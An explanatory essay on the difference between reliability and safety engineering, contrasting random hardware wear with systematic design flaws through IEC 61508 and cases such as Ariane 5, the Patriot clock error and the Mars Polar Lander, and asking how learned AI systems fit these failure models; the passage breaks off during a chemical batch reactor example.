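# Reliability and safety when systems fail through design flaws rather than wear

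## Reliability, safety and the vocabulary of failure

Safety engineering deals with preventing accidents, and reliability engineering deals with keeping equipment working. Both took shape after the Second World War, and they share most of their vocabulary. Much of the difference between them stems from a contrast between two kinds of failure. A ball bearing that was sound when it left the factory wears as it turns and eventually seizes, at a time that nobody can predict exactly and that varies from one bearing to the next. Software does not wear, so a program with a mistake in it gives the same wrong answer to the same input however long it has been in use, as does every other copy.

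Two claims recur in the safety literature. The first is that designed artefacts, especially software, fail systematically. Such a failure traces back to the requirements, the design or the code, recurs whenever the same conditions do, and can be removed only by changing the design. The second is that reliability does not establish safety, because a system can meet its specification every time and still hurt people. Both claims predate modern AI. It is less clear whether they apply to systems that learn their behaviour from data, since nobody wrote that behaviour line by line, and many such systems give different answers to the same question on different runs.

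### The basic terms

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function under stated conditions for a stated time. *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, since they did what they were designed to do, but that was not enough to prevent the collision. A reliability figure for one set of conditions may be a poor guide to another. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) points out that a bird strike is much more likely to cause an aircraft accident at Midway Island than at most other places, so a general figure is of little use to a pilot there.

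Safety is freedom from unacceptable loss, including death, injury, damaged property, a polluted river or a failed mission. The survey *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) adds that an accident must be unplanned, so a weapon that destroys its own launch vehicle has caused an accident, but one that destroys its target has not. Safety is a property of a whole system in its environment. One can assess the reliability of a car's brake on its own, but not its safety.

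A hazard is a system state between normal operation and loss that can lead to a loss under some conditions of the environment. Safety engineers focus on hazards because they are the part of an accident that engineers can control. In Rushby's example of air traffic control, the loss is a mid-air collision. Whether aircraft collide depends partly on whether the pilots notice each other and swerve in time, which the control system cannot affect. But the system can keep aircraft apart, so the hazard is two aircraft being closer than a set separation, say two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

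A failure is an event in which the system does not perform its specified function. A fault is a defect in a part or a design that can cause a failure when conditions trigger it. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) place an error between the two, defined as the part of the system's internal state that may cause a failure. Many errors never reach the output. They call a fault active when it is causing an error and dormant otherwise.

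Their definition of failure is wider than the one given here, because it also counts a service as failing when the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. A machine built faithfully to a bad specification has failed by their definition, but is perfectly reliable by the narrower one, which places the fault in the specification. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing reliability with safety. The wider one can make every accident a reliability failure by definition, since any accident can be described afterwards as a failure to meet some requirement that nobody wrote down.

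An example that Rushby takes from Leveson shows how much fault, failure and hazard can differ. A small program protects a nuclear reactor by comparing a list of plant readings with their limits, marking those out of bounds as "tripped", and shutting the reactor down if certain combinations are tripped. Suppose a defect makes the program stall partway down the list whenever a sensor returns a negative number. If no sensor ever does, the program has a fault but never fails, perhaps for the whole life of the plant. It fails when a negative number arrives, because it stalls and a watchdog timer cuts it off.

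Whether it is also a hazard depends on how the programmer marked the readings before checking them. If the programmer marked them all as normal, the unchecked ones stay marked normal, and a reactor that ought to shut down may keep running. If the programmer marked them all as tripped and then cleared them one by one, the unchecked ones stay marked tripped, and the worst likely result is an unnecessary shutdown. The plant is then, in Rushby's phrase, "unreliable, but not unsafe". A hazard can also arise when no part has failed, and Leveson's argument against equating reliability with safety starts from this point.

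### The arithmetic of random failure

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, traces the mathematics of reliability to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who used it to set profitable rates. It still describes populations whose members drop out at unpredictable times. The reliability function R(t) is the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. The failure rate h(t) is the rate at which the units still working at time t fail in the next instant, and it equals the negative of the derivative of ln R(t).

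In the simplest case the failure rate is a constant, λ. Every unit works at the start, so R(0) = 1, and integrating gives ln R(t) = −λt, or

R(t) = exp(−λt).

The mean time to failure is then 1/λ. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose onboard computer has a mean time to failure of 30 months, so λ is 1/30, or about 0.033 failures a month. The chance that the computer survives a 24-month mission is exp(−24/30), or 0.45. This is below one half even though the average life is longer than the mission, because a minority of long-lived computers pulls the mean up, while half fail within about 21 months. If the probe carries a second, identical computer that stays off until the first fails, the chance of having a working computer at 24 months rises to 0.81.

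A constant failure rate is a strong assumption, because it implies that a unit that has run for five years is as likely to fail in the next year as a new one. According to NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the same handbook, the exponential is the only lifetime distribution with a constant rate. The assumption is roughly true of many products for most of their lives. The failure rate tends to follow a "bathtub" curve with age. It is high for the first weeks or months, while manufacturing defects become apparent, stays level for years, and then rises as materials wear out. The exponential formula describes the level stretch.

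Minitab's *Uses of the exponential distribution to model reliability data*, a help page for statistical software, lists ball bearings among the parts for which engineers should not use the exponential distribution. Such parts need a distribution whose failure rate rises with age. NIST gives the example of fuel pumps that follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours. The Weibull is a two-parameter family that includes the exponential as a special case. At 800 hours of use a year, the share of pumps that fail within five years is 1 − exp(−(4,000/8,000)^1.5), or about 30 per cent. Like the exponential model, this one treats the pumps as separate units, each failing at its own time.

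A program with a built-in mistake doesn't fit that picture well, because nothing in it decays. It fails when an input triggers the mistake, so any failure rate that engineers measure depends on both the program and the inputs it receives, and will change if those inputs do. Engineers disagree about whether such a rate should be called a probability of failure.

### Why independence matters

On paper, reserve parts make a system far more reliable. Suppose a system has two parts, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing during a mission, and works as long as either part does. The probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. If the failures are independent, the second factor is still 1 in 1,000, and the product is 1 in 1,000,000. A third such part, also failing independently, would reduce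 the probability to 1 in a billion.

How much the duplicate helps depends on the second factor. Suppose the two parts are copies of one program reading the same input, and only a mistake in the code can make them fail. Then the second copy fails whenever the first does, so the factor is 1 and the probability of losing both is still 1 in 1,000, no better than with a single copy.

Real equipment usually falls in between, because separate parts share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a manufacturer. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly separate parts. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, puts the typical share of common causes at one tenth of all failures. For the pair above, this means that 1 in 10,000 of each part's 1-in-1,000 chance of failing comes from something that disables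 both at once. The remaining 9 in 10,000 is independent, and squaring it adds less than one in a million. The pair therefore fails with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the parts were fully independent. Adding a third identical part barely changes the figure, because a common cause would disable that part too. One tenth is a rule of thumb and will be wrong for many systems, but even a share of one hundredth would make the pair about ten times more likely to fail than if its parts were fully independent.

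Multiplying the probabilities is therefore only as sound as the reason for assuming independence, and for physical parts that reason is often decent. Leveson writes that nuclear engineers treat a plant's successive barriers as statistically independent because they work on different physical principles. She adds that replacing physical devices with software invalidates this assumption, which slowed the introduction of computers into the industry. Rushby similarly writes that voting among redundant components requires failures to be independent or very nearly so, which is reasonable for physical faults in hardware but "more questionable" for faults of software design.

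### Fly-fix-fly

Engineers have traditionally found flaws that remain in a design after it enters service through a method called fly-fix-fly. They operate the system, investigate its accidents, correct their causes and operate it again. Over time, the corrections become part of standards and codes of practice. Leveson thinks the method works well for commercial aircraft, whose designs change slowly enough for old lessons to stay relevant.

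Fly-fix-fly worked badly for the early American intercontinental missiles. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos. An Air Force manual that Leveson quotes describes a silo elevator whose designers had sized the counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, without considering that a crew might need to lower one. The first time a crew tried, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, then the missile dropped and destroyed the silo. Correcting the counterweights afterwards would have prevented only a second accident of the same kind. Investigators found so many other deficiencies that the Air Force retired the weapon system, because modifying it would have cost too much. The Defense Department concluded that fly-fix-fly was too costly in general and, for nuclear weapons, unacceptable.

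### Learned systems and the choice of a failure model

A learned system's behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules written by hand. Its developers gather data, which for a language model means a very large body of text. They then choose an objective, a numerical score for the system's outputs. A language model's first objective is usually to give high probability to the fragment of text that comes next, and later rounds may reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Training adjusts the parameters, often billions of numbers, in many small steps that improve the score. When training ends, the developers normally freeze the parameters, and every copy runs on the same ones. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and the software around it usually draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats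 the process.

Such a system therefore resembles both a bearing and a program. Its parameters are the same in every copy from the first day, as a mistake in code would be. Its outputs vary from run to run, so a wrong answer can look like bad luck. But if a model gets a question wrong on three runs in ten, nothing has degraded on those three runs. The failure rate results from the parameters and is the same in every copy.

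What engineers can expect from testing depends on which model of failure they adopt. Where parts wear, they run a batch of units, count the failures and estimate the failure rate, λ. If failures are too rare to count, they heat the parts to make them fail sooner. By NIST's figures, going from 25°C to 125°C can bring on some kinds of failure 133 times sooner. A design flaw involves no physical process that engineers could speed up. They can test one copy in place of all the others, but a test exposes only the flaws that its inputs trigger. Leveson told MIT News that engineers could test the simpler electromechanical systems of the past exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them, which left component failures as the cause of accidents. Exhaustive testing is no longer possible once a system contains much software.

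The value of redundancy likewise depends on the kind of failure. A second copy of a learned model is useful if a server loses power, but much less useful against a mistake in the parameters, unless random sampling sometimes avoids that mistake.

Wear and design flaws differ most in how they are repaired. Replacing a worn part returns a machine to its old failure rate. Replacing a flawed program with another copy of itself achieves nothing, but correcting the design fixes every copy that receives the correction. Programmers can usually find and change the faulty lines in handwritten code, but faults in a learned system are rarely so easy to locate. Its developers usually train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, which changes parameters that the rest of its behaviour also depends on.

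## Random failures and systematic failures

IEC 61508 formally defines the difference between the worn bearing and the flawed program. It is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when a tank overheats. The definitions are in its fourth part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Other industries have adapted the standard, and ISO 26262 is the version for road vehicles. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date of the next edition, and the IEC says its scope will include a clarification on AI.

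### The definitions

A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from one or more of the ways hardware can degrade. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Eliminating it requires modifying the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation "or other relevant factors".

According to notes to the definitions, equipment contains many parts that degrade by different mechanisms and at different speeds, so it fails at predictable rates but at unpredictable times. Engineers can therefore quantify random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy. The IEC says they cannot do this for systematic failures, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. The notes also list two ways to recognise a systematic failure: repairing the equipment without modifying it usually leaves the cause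 in place, and engineers can deliberately cause the failure by simulating its cause.

The examples of causes are all human errors, whether in the safety requirements, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of hardware, or in software. Under a final note, however, every failure of a safety-related system counts as either a random hardware failure or a systematic one. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that "systematic" therefore covers any failure that is not a random hardware failure. He adds that "random" here means "that your kit breaks", not what statisticians mean by the word.

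A failure that occurs at an unpredictable time without any hardware having degraded fits neither definition well, although the final note makes it systematic by default. ISO 26262 handles such cases better because it defines a random hardware failure as one that can occur unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and that follows a probability distribution, without mentioning degradation.

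### Numbers for hardware, procedures for design

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk the function has to remove. Each level has a numerical target, which is the average probability of a dangerous failure when the function is needed if that happens rarely, or the frequency of dangerous failures per hour if the function works often or continuously. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the ranges and relates them to random hardware failures.

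| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL 2 function must fail less than once in 100 demands or, if it runs continuously, less than about once in 100 years. Lundteigen and Rausand give railway signalling as a typical use of SIL 4. The IEC does not let anyone claim failure figures lower than the SIL 4 range for a single system, because it regards the bottom of that range as the best that engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex equipment.

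For hardware, engineers can calculate whether a function meets its target. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks at a constant rate of one in a million per hour and a crew tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The chance that the valve has stuck rises from almost zero just after a test to about 8,760 in a million just before the next one. The average over the year is about half of that, or 0.0044, which is in the range for SIL 2. Monthly tests would reduce the average to about 0.0004, which is in the range for SIL 3.

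No such calculation exists for a mistake in the program that controls the valve. If the annual test does not trigger the mistake this year, it will not trigger it next year, and testing monthly would make no difference. For such faults the IEC uses a different measure, systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014), a presentation by the consultancy Silmetric, quotes its definition as a measure of confidence that an element's protection against systematic failure meets the requirements of a given SIL.

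Developers earn that confidence by the way they work. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that the standard lists techniques for development and analysis, and that a developer who has used more of them can claim a higher capability. A component with SC 3 is fit for a SIL 3 function, but one with SC 2 is not. Ladkin thinks the general idea is "sort of right". He would put more trust in a program written in SPARK, a language designed for mathematical proof, and translated by verified compilers than in unchecked code from an unknown contractor. But he calls the method "check-boxy", because it records whether developers used formal methods, but not how, why or for what.

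To claim a SIL, a developer must meet the hardware target and also that level's requirements for the software and the rest of the design. The IEC writes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet it allows a developer who has met every requirement to claim that the whole function achieves its numerical target. Only the hardware part of that claim comes from failure data. The rest depends on the judgement that a careful enough process leaves few enough mistakes, and engineers still argue about whether a design flaw can have a probability.

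### Software as pure design

Software therefore falls entirely on the systematic side. Leveson explains why in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a study of five losses. Computer hardware can break, but software is "pure design", separate from the chips that run it, so every software error is a design error. She doubts that "failure" is the right word for what software does, and notes that techniques developed for random wear-out are not very effective against design errors.

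The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Software Never Fails* takes this idea to its extreme by defining a failure as an event in which a component goes from working to not working, as when a fan blade snaps. A design error is there from the start, even if nobody notices it for years. Nothing in the program changes on the day of the accident, so by this definition the program has not failed.

This is partly a matter of definition. If a program's behaviour is judged against its own code, the claim is trivially true, because the code defines what counts as correct. But programs often fail when judged against a specification written separately from the code. The reactor program described earlier, which stalls on a negative number, fails in this ordinary sense because its specification required it to check the whole list.

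The post's practical advice holds despite this objection. The post describes a database that sometimes fills its own disk with log entries. Treating this like a power supply failure, by assigning it an annual failure rate and adding a backup server, may not help, because the commands that fill one disk may well fill the other. It is better to find out which conditions trigger the logging and prevent them, which engineers cannot do for a fan blade.

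### Ariane 5

The Ariane 5's engineers prepared carefully for hardware failures, but in June 1996 they lost the first rocket to a design flaw about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The official account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket measured its position with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. It carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside as a backup, and the main flight computer would switch to the backup if it detected a failure in the active unit. The engineers had taken the design, and the software in particular, almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

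The software included a routine for aligning the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the unit entered flight mode a few seconds before lift-off, and the routine kept running for 50 seconds after that. This let controllers restart a countdown halted at the last moment without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, and the routine's results were meaningless after lift-off. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same, presumably because they were reluctant to alter software that worked.

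One number the routine calculated, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The developers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they added protection to four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was correct for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, but the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's specification.

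About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the value became too large to convert, and the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. Both units did this almost simultaneously because they were running the same code and measuring the same motion. The flight computer then misread a diagnostic message from a unit that had shut down as flight data, and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

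Shutting down is a sensible response to a broken processor, because a backup that fails independently will almost certainly still be working. The Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to "the culture within the Ariane programme of only addressing random hardware failures". Both units shared the same flaw, so both shut down, although the Board described them as "still healthy". Even with the flaw, the computers could have kept running and supplied their best estimate of the rocket's attitude.

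The failure also meets the IEC's test of reproducibility. The Board reproduced it in simulation afterwards. The supplier could have reproduced it beforehand by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it artificial acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but nobody ran that test. The supplier had tested the units in environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, which is a way to find weak hardware. In simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced the units with software models. The Board concluded that the programme had assumed software was correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming it is faulty until shown to be correct.

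### What would remove the cause?

Most failures are harder to classify than this one. One test, based on the IEC's definition, is to ask what it would take to remove the cause.

Some bugs look random because they appear only occasionally. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Entropic Thoughts describes how an operator who typed fast enough could set off the high-power beam when it should have been off. The failure seemed random because most operators usually typed more slowly, but the same keystrokes at the same speed produced the same result. A new machine of the same design would have behaved the same way, and only a design change could remove the flaw.

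Other timing bugs depend on microsecond differences that no one records, and engineers may never reproduce them. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, considers whether "random" might simply mean "not reproducible". Under that definition, the label would depend on the investigators' skill, and a bug would change from random to systematic when someone found its trigger. If failures are classified by what would remove their cause, the label stays the same after the trigger is found.

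A program can also seem to wear out. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's auditors, found that the battery's aim had steadily worsened over the 100 hours or more since its operators last restarted it.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer kept only the first 24 or so. Skeel calculates in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the clock was therefore wrong by 360,000/1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds. The radar searched for each target in a small region of sky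 around its predicted position, and by the GAO's figures this error moved the region by 687 metres. The battery would have begun to lose its targets after about 20 hours.

Skeel adds that the rounding should not have mattered. To predict where a missile will be, the program needs only the time between two radar pulses, and subtracting two times with nearly the same error gives almost the right difference. But when the Army adapted the software for fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a more accurate time conversion and did not use it everywhere it was needed. The program then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error in the result.

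Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, much as a new bearing restores a machine. But bearings wear out at different times, while every Patriot with this software would have been wrong by 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. Restarting also left the flaw in place, so the error began to grow again at once. Corrected software fixed the flaw, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. Under the IEC's definition, a change in operating procedure, such as an order to restart every eight hours, could also have been a remedy. In its message to users on 21 February, the Army warned only of "very long run times" and did not specify how long.

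Errors caused by radiation are harder to classify. High-energy particles from space sometimes strike a memory cell and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. No one can predict when this will happen, and it doesn't damage the chip. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a reply to Ladkin, Morgan (2018) objected that such an event is physically random but hardly counts as "degradation", so the IEC's definition of a random hardware failure seems incomplete.

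An event of this kind probably caused the grounding of some 6,000 Airbus aircraft in November 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on autopilot had pitched nose-down for four or five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026) reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and that 22 people suffered minor injuries. The command came from one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, which control pitch and roll. Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Belgian space-weather specialists at SIDC found that no solar particle storm was under way that day and consider a cosmic ray more likely (*Single Event Upset*). Nobody observed the particle, and Airbus inferred it by ruling out every other explanation it could test. The US investigation was still open in August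 2026.

Airlines could not prevent cosmic rays, so the remedy was to change the software. Before each affected aircraft's next passenger flight, they had to replace version L104 with the earlier L103+ or fit a computer that already had L103+. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, describes the problem as "a susceptibility introduced by a software update".

Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggests one way that software could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. If a new version adds a rule that moves the elevator under certain conditions, then a flipped bit that falsely indicates those conditions has an effect it did not have before. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, guesses that the new function lacked the usual protections. He had worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, where his team kept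 three copies of every critical value so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. Airbus has not published the details, so both explanations are conjecture.

The bit flip was therefore random, but the failure to tolerate it was systematic, because every aircraft with L104 carried the weakness and a change of design removed it. A similar combination put a Qantas A330 into a dive in 2008. One of its three air data units began sending false spikes, and a limitation in the flight control software allowed a rare pattern of them to pitch the nose down. Such an accident has both a random and a systematic cause, each with a different remedy, so a single label does not fit it.

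When a design mistake makes a part wear out early, the resulting failures fit both the random and systematic labels. Analog Devices gives the example of a designer who chooses a 3-volt capacitor for a circuit that needs a 5-volt one. The capacitors degrade physically and fail at unpredictable times, which satisfies the definition of a random hardware failure. But the mistake is in every unit, so a replacement capacitor of the same type will also wear out early, and the cause remains until somebody corrects the parts list.

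### Whether any failure is random

The capacitor example leads to a more radical argument, which Analog Devices makes by considering each part of the bathtub curve. If parts wear out during the product's service life, the designer should have chosen parts that last longer. If they fail in the first weeks, the manufacturer should have screened out the weak ones or eliminated the defect from its process. The remaining failures are scattered across the long middle period. When engineers examine a chip that failed in those years, they may well find that it would have survived with a wider metal track or a thicker connection. If too high a voltage destroyed the chip, either the manual was wrong or the customer ignored it. Each failure has a definite cause that some modification would have removed, which is almost word for word the definition of a systematic failure.

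Replacing a worn bearing without modifying anything leaves the cause of the failure in place, because the new bearing will wear as well. Restarting the Patriot likewise left the cause in place. The argument also covers bit flips. Daniels notes that radiation-hardened chips exist, and that airliners do without them because they are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power. The argument seems correct as a reading of the IEC's wording.

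Analog Devices asks whether random failures are those whose prevention would require "an unpalatable design change", such as a move to a more expensive manufacturing process. If so, the word "random" partly reflects a manufacturer's decision to accept a known rate of failure rather than pay to remove its causes.

A more important difference also remains, in how the causes of failure are distributed among the copies. The wear of a bearing may be just as deterministic as the overflow of an integer, but a thousand bearings differ in their microscopic flaws, lubrication and loads, so they fail at different times. This variety gives the population a steady failure rate and makes a spare worth having. A thousand Ariane 5 reference units on the same flight path would all shut down together, because the same overflow would occur in each.

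This reading also covers failures that are partly random and partly systematic. Under-specified capacitors still vary in how long they last, so a duplicate helps for a while, although both will fail sooner than the designer planned. A particle strikes one computer and not its neighbour, so the neighbour can take over. According to New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026), the aircraft's other elevator computer took over within seconds and levelled the nose, even though the whole fleet shared the weakness.

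Engineers often have to act before they know whether a failure is random or systematic. Analog Devices cites advice from Exida, a safety consultancy, to treat every failure in the field as random until proven otherwise, presumably because this obliges the designer to add diagnostics or redundancy. Analog Devices doubts this advice because a systematic failure exposes every device of that type, and Ariane 5 supports its doubts. Treating a failure as random is cautious only if a spare would help. After the JetBlue flight, mechanics replaced the suspect computer, tested the system, found no further faults and recorded it as fit for service. This would have been a complete repair if the computer had been broken, but four weeks later Airbus reported that the weakness came with the software, which thousands of other aircraft were still using.

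## Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Both of Ariane 5's reference units shut down because their specification required it. Leveson thinks many accidents happen this way, with every component working as specified, and that engineers who focus only on preventing failures will miss them. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she writes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". This claim replaces the first mistaken assumption on her list, that accidents will not occur if nothing fails.

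### The argument

Leveson starts from the point that engineers judge reliability against a specification, so a part that meets its specification has not failed, even if the result is harmful. Accidents can happen while every part meets its specification. She calls these component interaction accidents, because they result from what the parts do together. In a component failure accident, one or more parts break. More reliable parts would prevent some component failure accidents, but not interaction accidents, where the parts were already behaving as specified. High reliability is therefore not sufficient for safety.

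Reliability is not necessary for safety either, because a part can fail without creating a hazard, and designers often arrange for this. On many trains the brakes come on when the pressure in the air pipe drops, so a burst hose delays the train without making it unsafe. An operator who ignores a procedure is also unreliable by definition, yet operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that did not suit the circumstances. By contrast, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to an accident in 1979 by following their training. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise sociologists for calling successful rule-breaking "reliable" and describe it instead as "unreliable but safe".

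The claim that safety does not require reliability needs a qualification. A part can fail safely only if the system has a safe state and a way to reach it. Leveson notes that a nuclear plant can rely on shutting down, whereas an aircraft in flight often cannot. The safety of an airliner over an ocean depends largely on its engines and controls continuing to work. Even the train needs brakes that grip when the pressure drops. The claim is therefore best understood to mean that only some functions have to be reliable.

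Even a system that is reliable as a whole, and not just in its components, can be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals without interruption while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. She also describes someone firing a gun in a large deserted area, pointing it away from themselves. The gun is reliable, and with nobody nearby it is also safe. If the same person fires it in a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable but people may die, so testing the gun alone could not distinguish the two situations.

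### Conflicts between reliability and safety

Sometimes making a system more reliable makes it less safe, or the reverse. A stronger tank will rupture less often, but when it does, the pressure inside will be higher and the damage may be greater. *Engineering a Safer World* also gives the example of nuclear weapons, where the most effective protections against accidental detonation, other than not building the weapon, make intentional detonation less likely to succeed. More commonly, designers have to decide whether a system should switch to a safe state or continue its task when it is unclear whether continuing is safe.

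Some of Leveson's other examples are really conflicts between safety and output. Air traffic controllers could handle more aircraft by letting them fly closer together. Dulac and colleagues suggest that aircraft carriers could have fewer accidents if they slowed landings and let only the most experienced pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but crews would then get less training for combat. Whether such a carrier would be less *reliable* depends on whether its specification includes a landing rate.

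### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's main example of an interaction accident is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so the cause is uncertain. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded that the software most likely switched off the descent engines too early. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* explains how this could have happened.

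The lander had three legs, which unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres while it was still hanging from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg produced a signal when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software would cut them off as soon as one leg signalled contact.

The jolt of unfolding could also set off the sensors. In tests, the false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It would therefore miss any false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds and register any that lasted 20 milliseconds or more. Whether it registered a signal between those lengths depended on timing. A 15-millisecond signal, for example, had an even chance of covering two readings.

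This should not have mattered at 1,500 metres, because the software could not cut off the engines until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. But the software was already reading the sensors and storing the results. The engineers had started the readings early to keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes in workload had caused problems on other missions.

About a minute after the legs unfolded, the lander reached 40 metres, and the software checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. The jolt was long over, so every sensor was off and passed the check. The stored touchdown was still in memory because the program had no instruction to clear it. The software was now allowed to act on a stored touchdown if the sensor had passed the check, so it cut off the engines.

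The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so a fall from 40 metres would have increased its speed to √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour), which is enough to destroy it.

To see how likely this was, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The longest false signals lasted 26.5 milliseconds in the first test and 25 in the second, long enough for the software to cut off the engines both times. This is strong evidence that Mars Polar Lander's engines stopped early if it got that far in working order, but it may not have. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes that the investigators considered plausible, including loss of control and terrain beyond what the lander was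 designed for. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander NOT Found* (2005) reports that a search of images from orbit did not settle the matter.

The team discovered the flaw by accident during a test of the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the button that simulated touchdown, but did so too early and let go, and the engines later cut off before landing. Adding one line of code to clear the stored value corrected the problem.

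### Which part failed?

Thomas (2024), a colleague of Leveson's at MIT, writes in the slides *STPA Introduction*, "No single component failed!" The lander's legs vibrated within their design limits, the sensors responded to the vibration, and the software, as specified, cut off the engines after a touchdown signal.

JPL's account makes the answer less clear for the software. The engineers responsible for the whole spacecraft had required the software not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40. They meant this to protect against failed sensors and false signals, but did not write down that purpose. When the project wrote the software specification from the system requirements, it included the neighbouring requirements but left this one out.

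The program therefore met the software specification that the programmers worked from, but it clearly violated the original system requirements. Leveson's description of the software as correct is accurate only relative to the software specification.

The project team missed several chances to find the flaw. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent from the code review two weeks later, and nobody there mentioned the signals. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing, so no signal got through. They corrected the wiring and checked that pushing on the feet produced a touchdown signal, but did not unfold the legs again. Tests of individual software units checked only the requirements in the software specification, so they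 could not reveal that one was missing.

The lander is a good example of an unsafe system made of parts that were reliable by their own specifications. But the lander as a whole was not reliable, because it failed at its one obvious function, landing. The polluting chemical plant is therefore better evidence that a reliable system can be unsafe.

### The batch reactor

An accident at a chemical reactor in England had the same structure as the lander accident but a simpler mechanism. Leveson takes the example from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which removed the heat of the reaction. The plant's managers did not want the computer to make changes during a fault, so the programmers were told to make it leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm.

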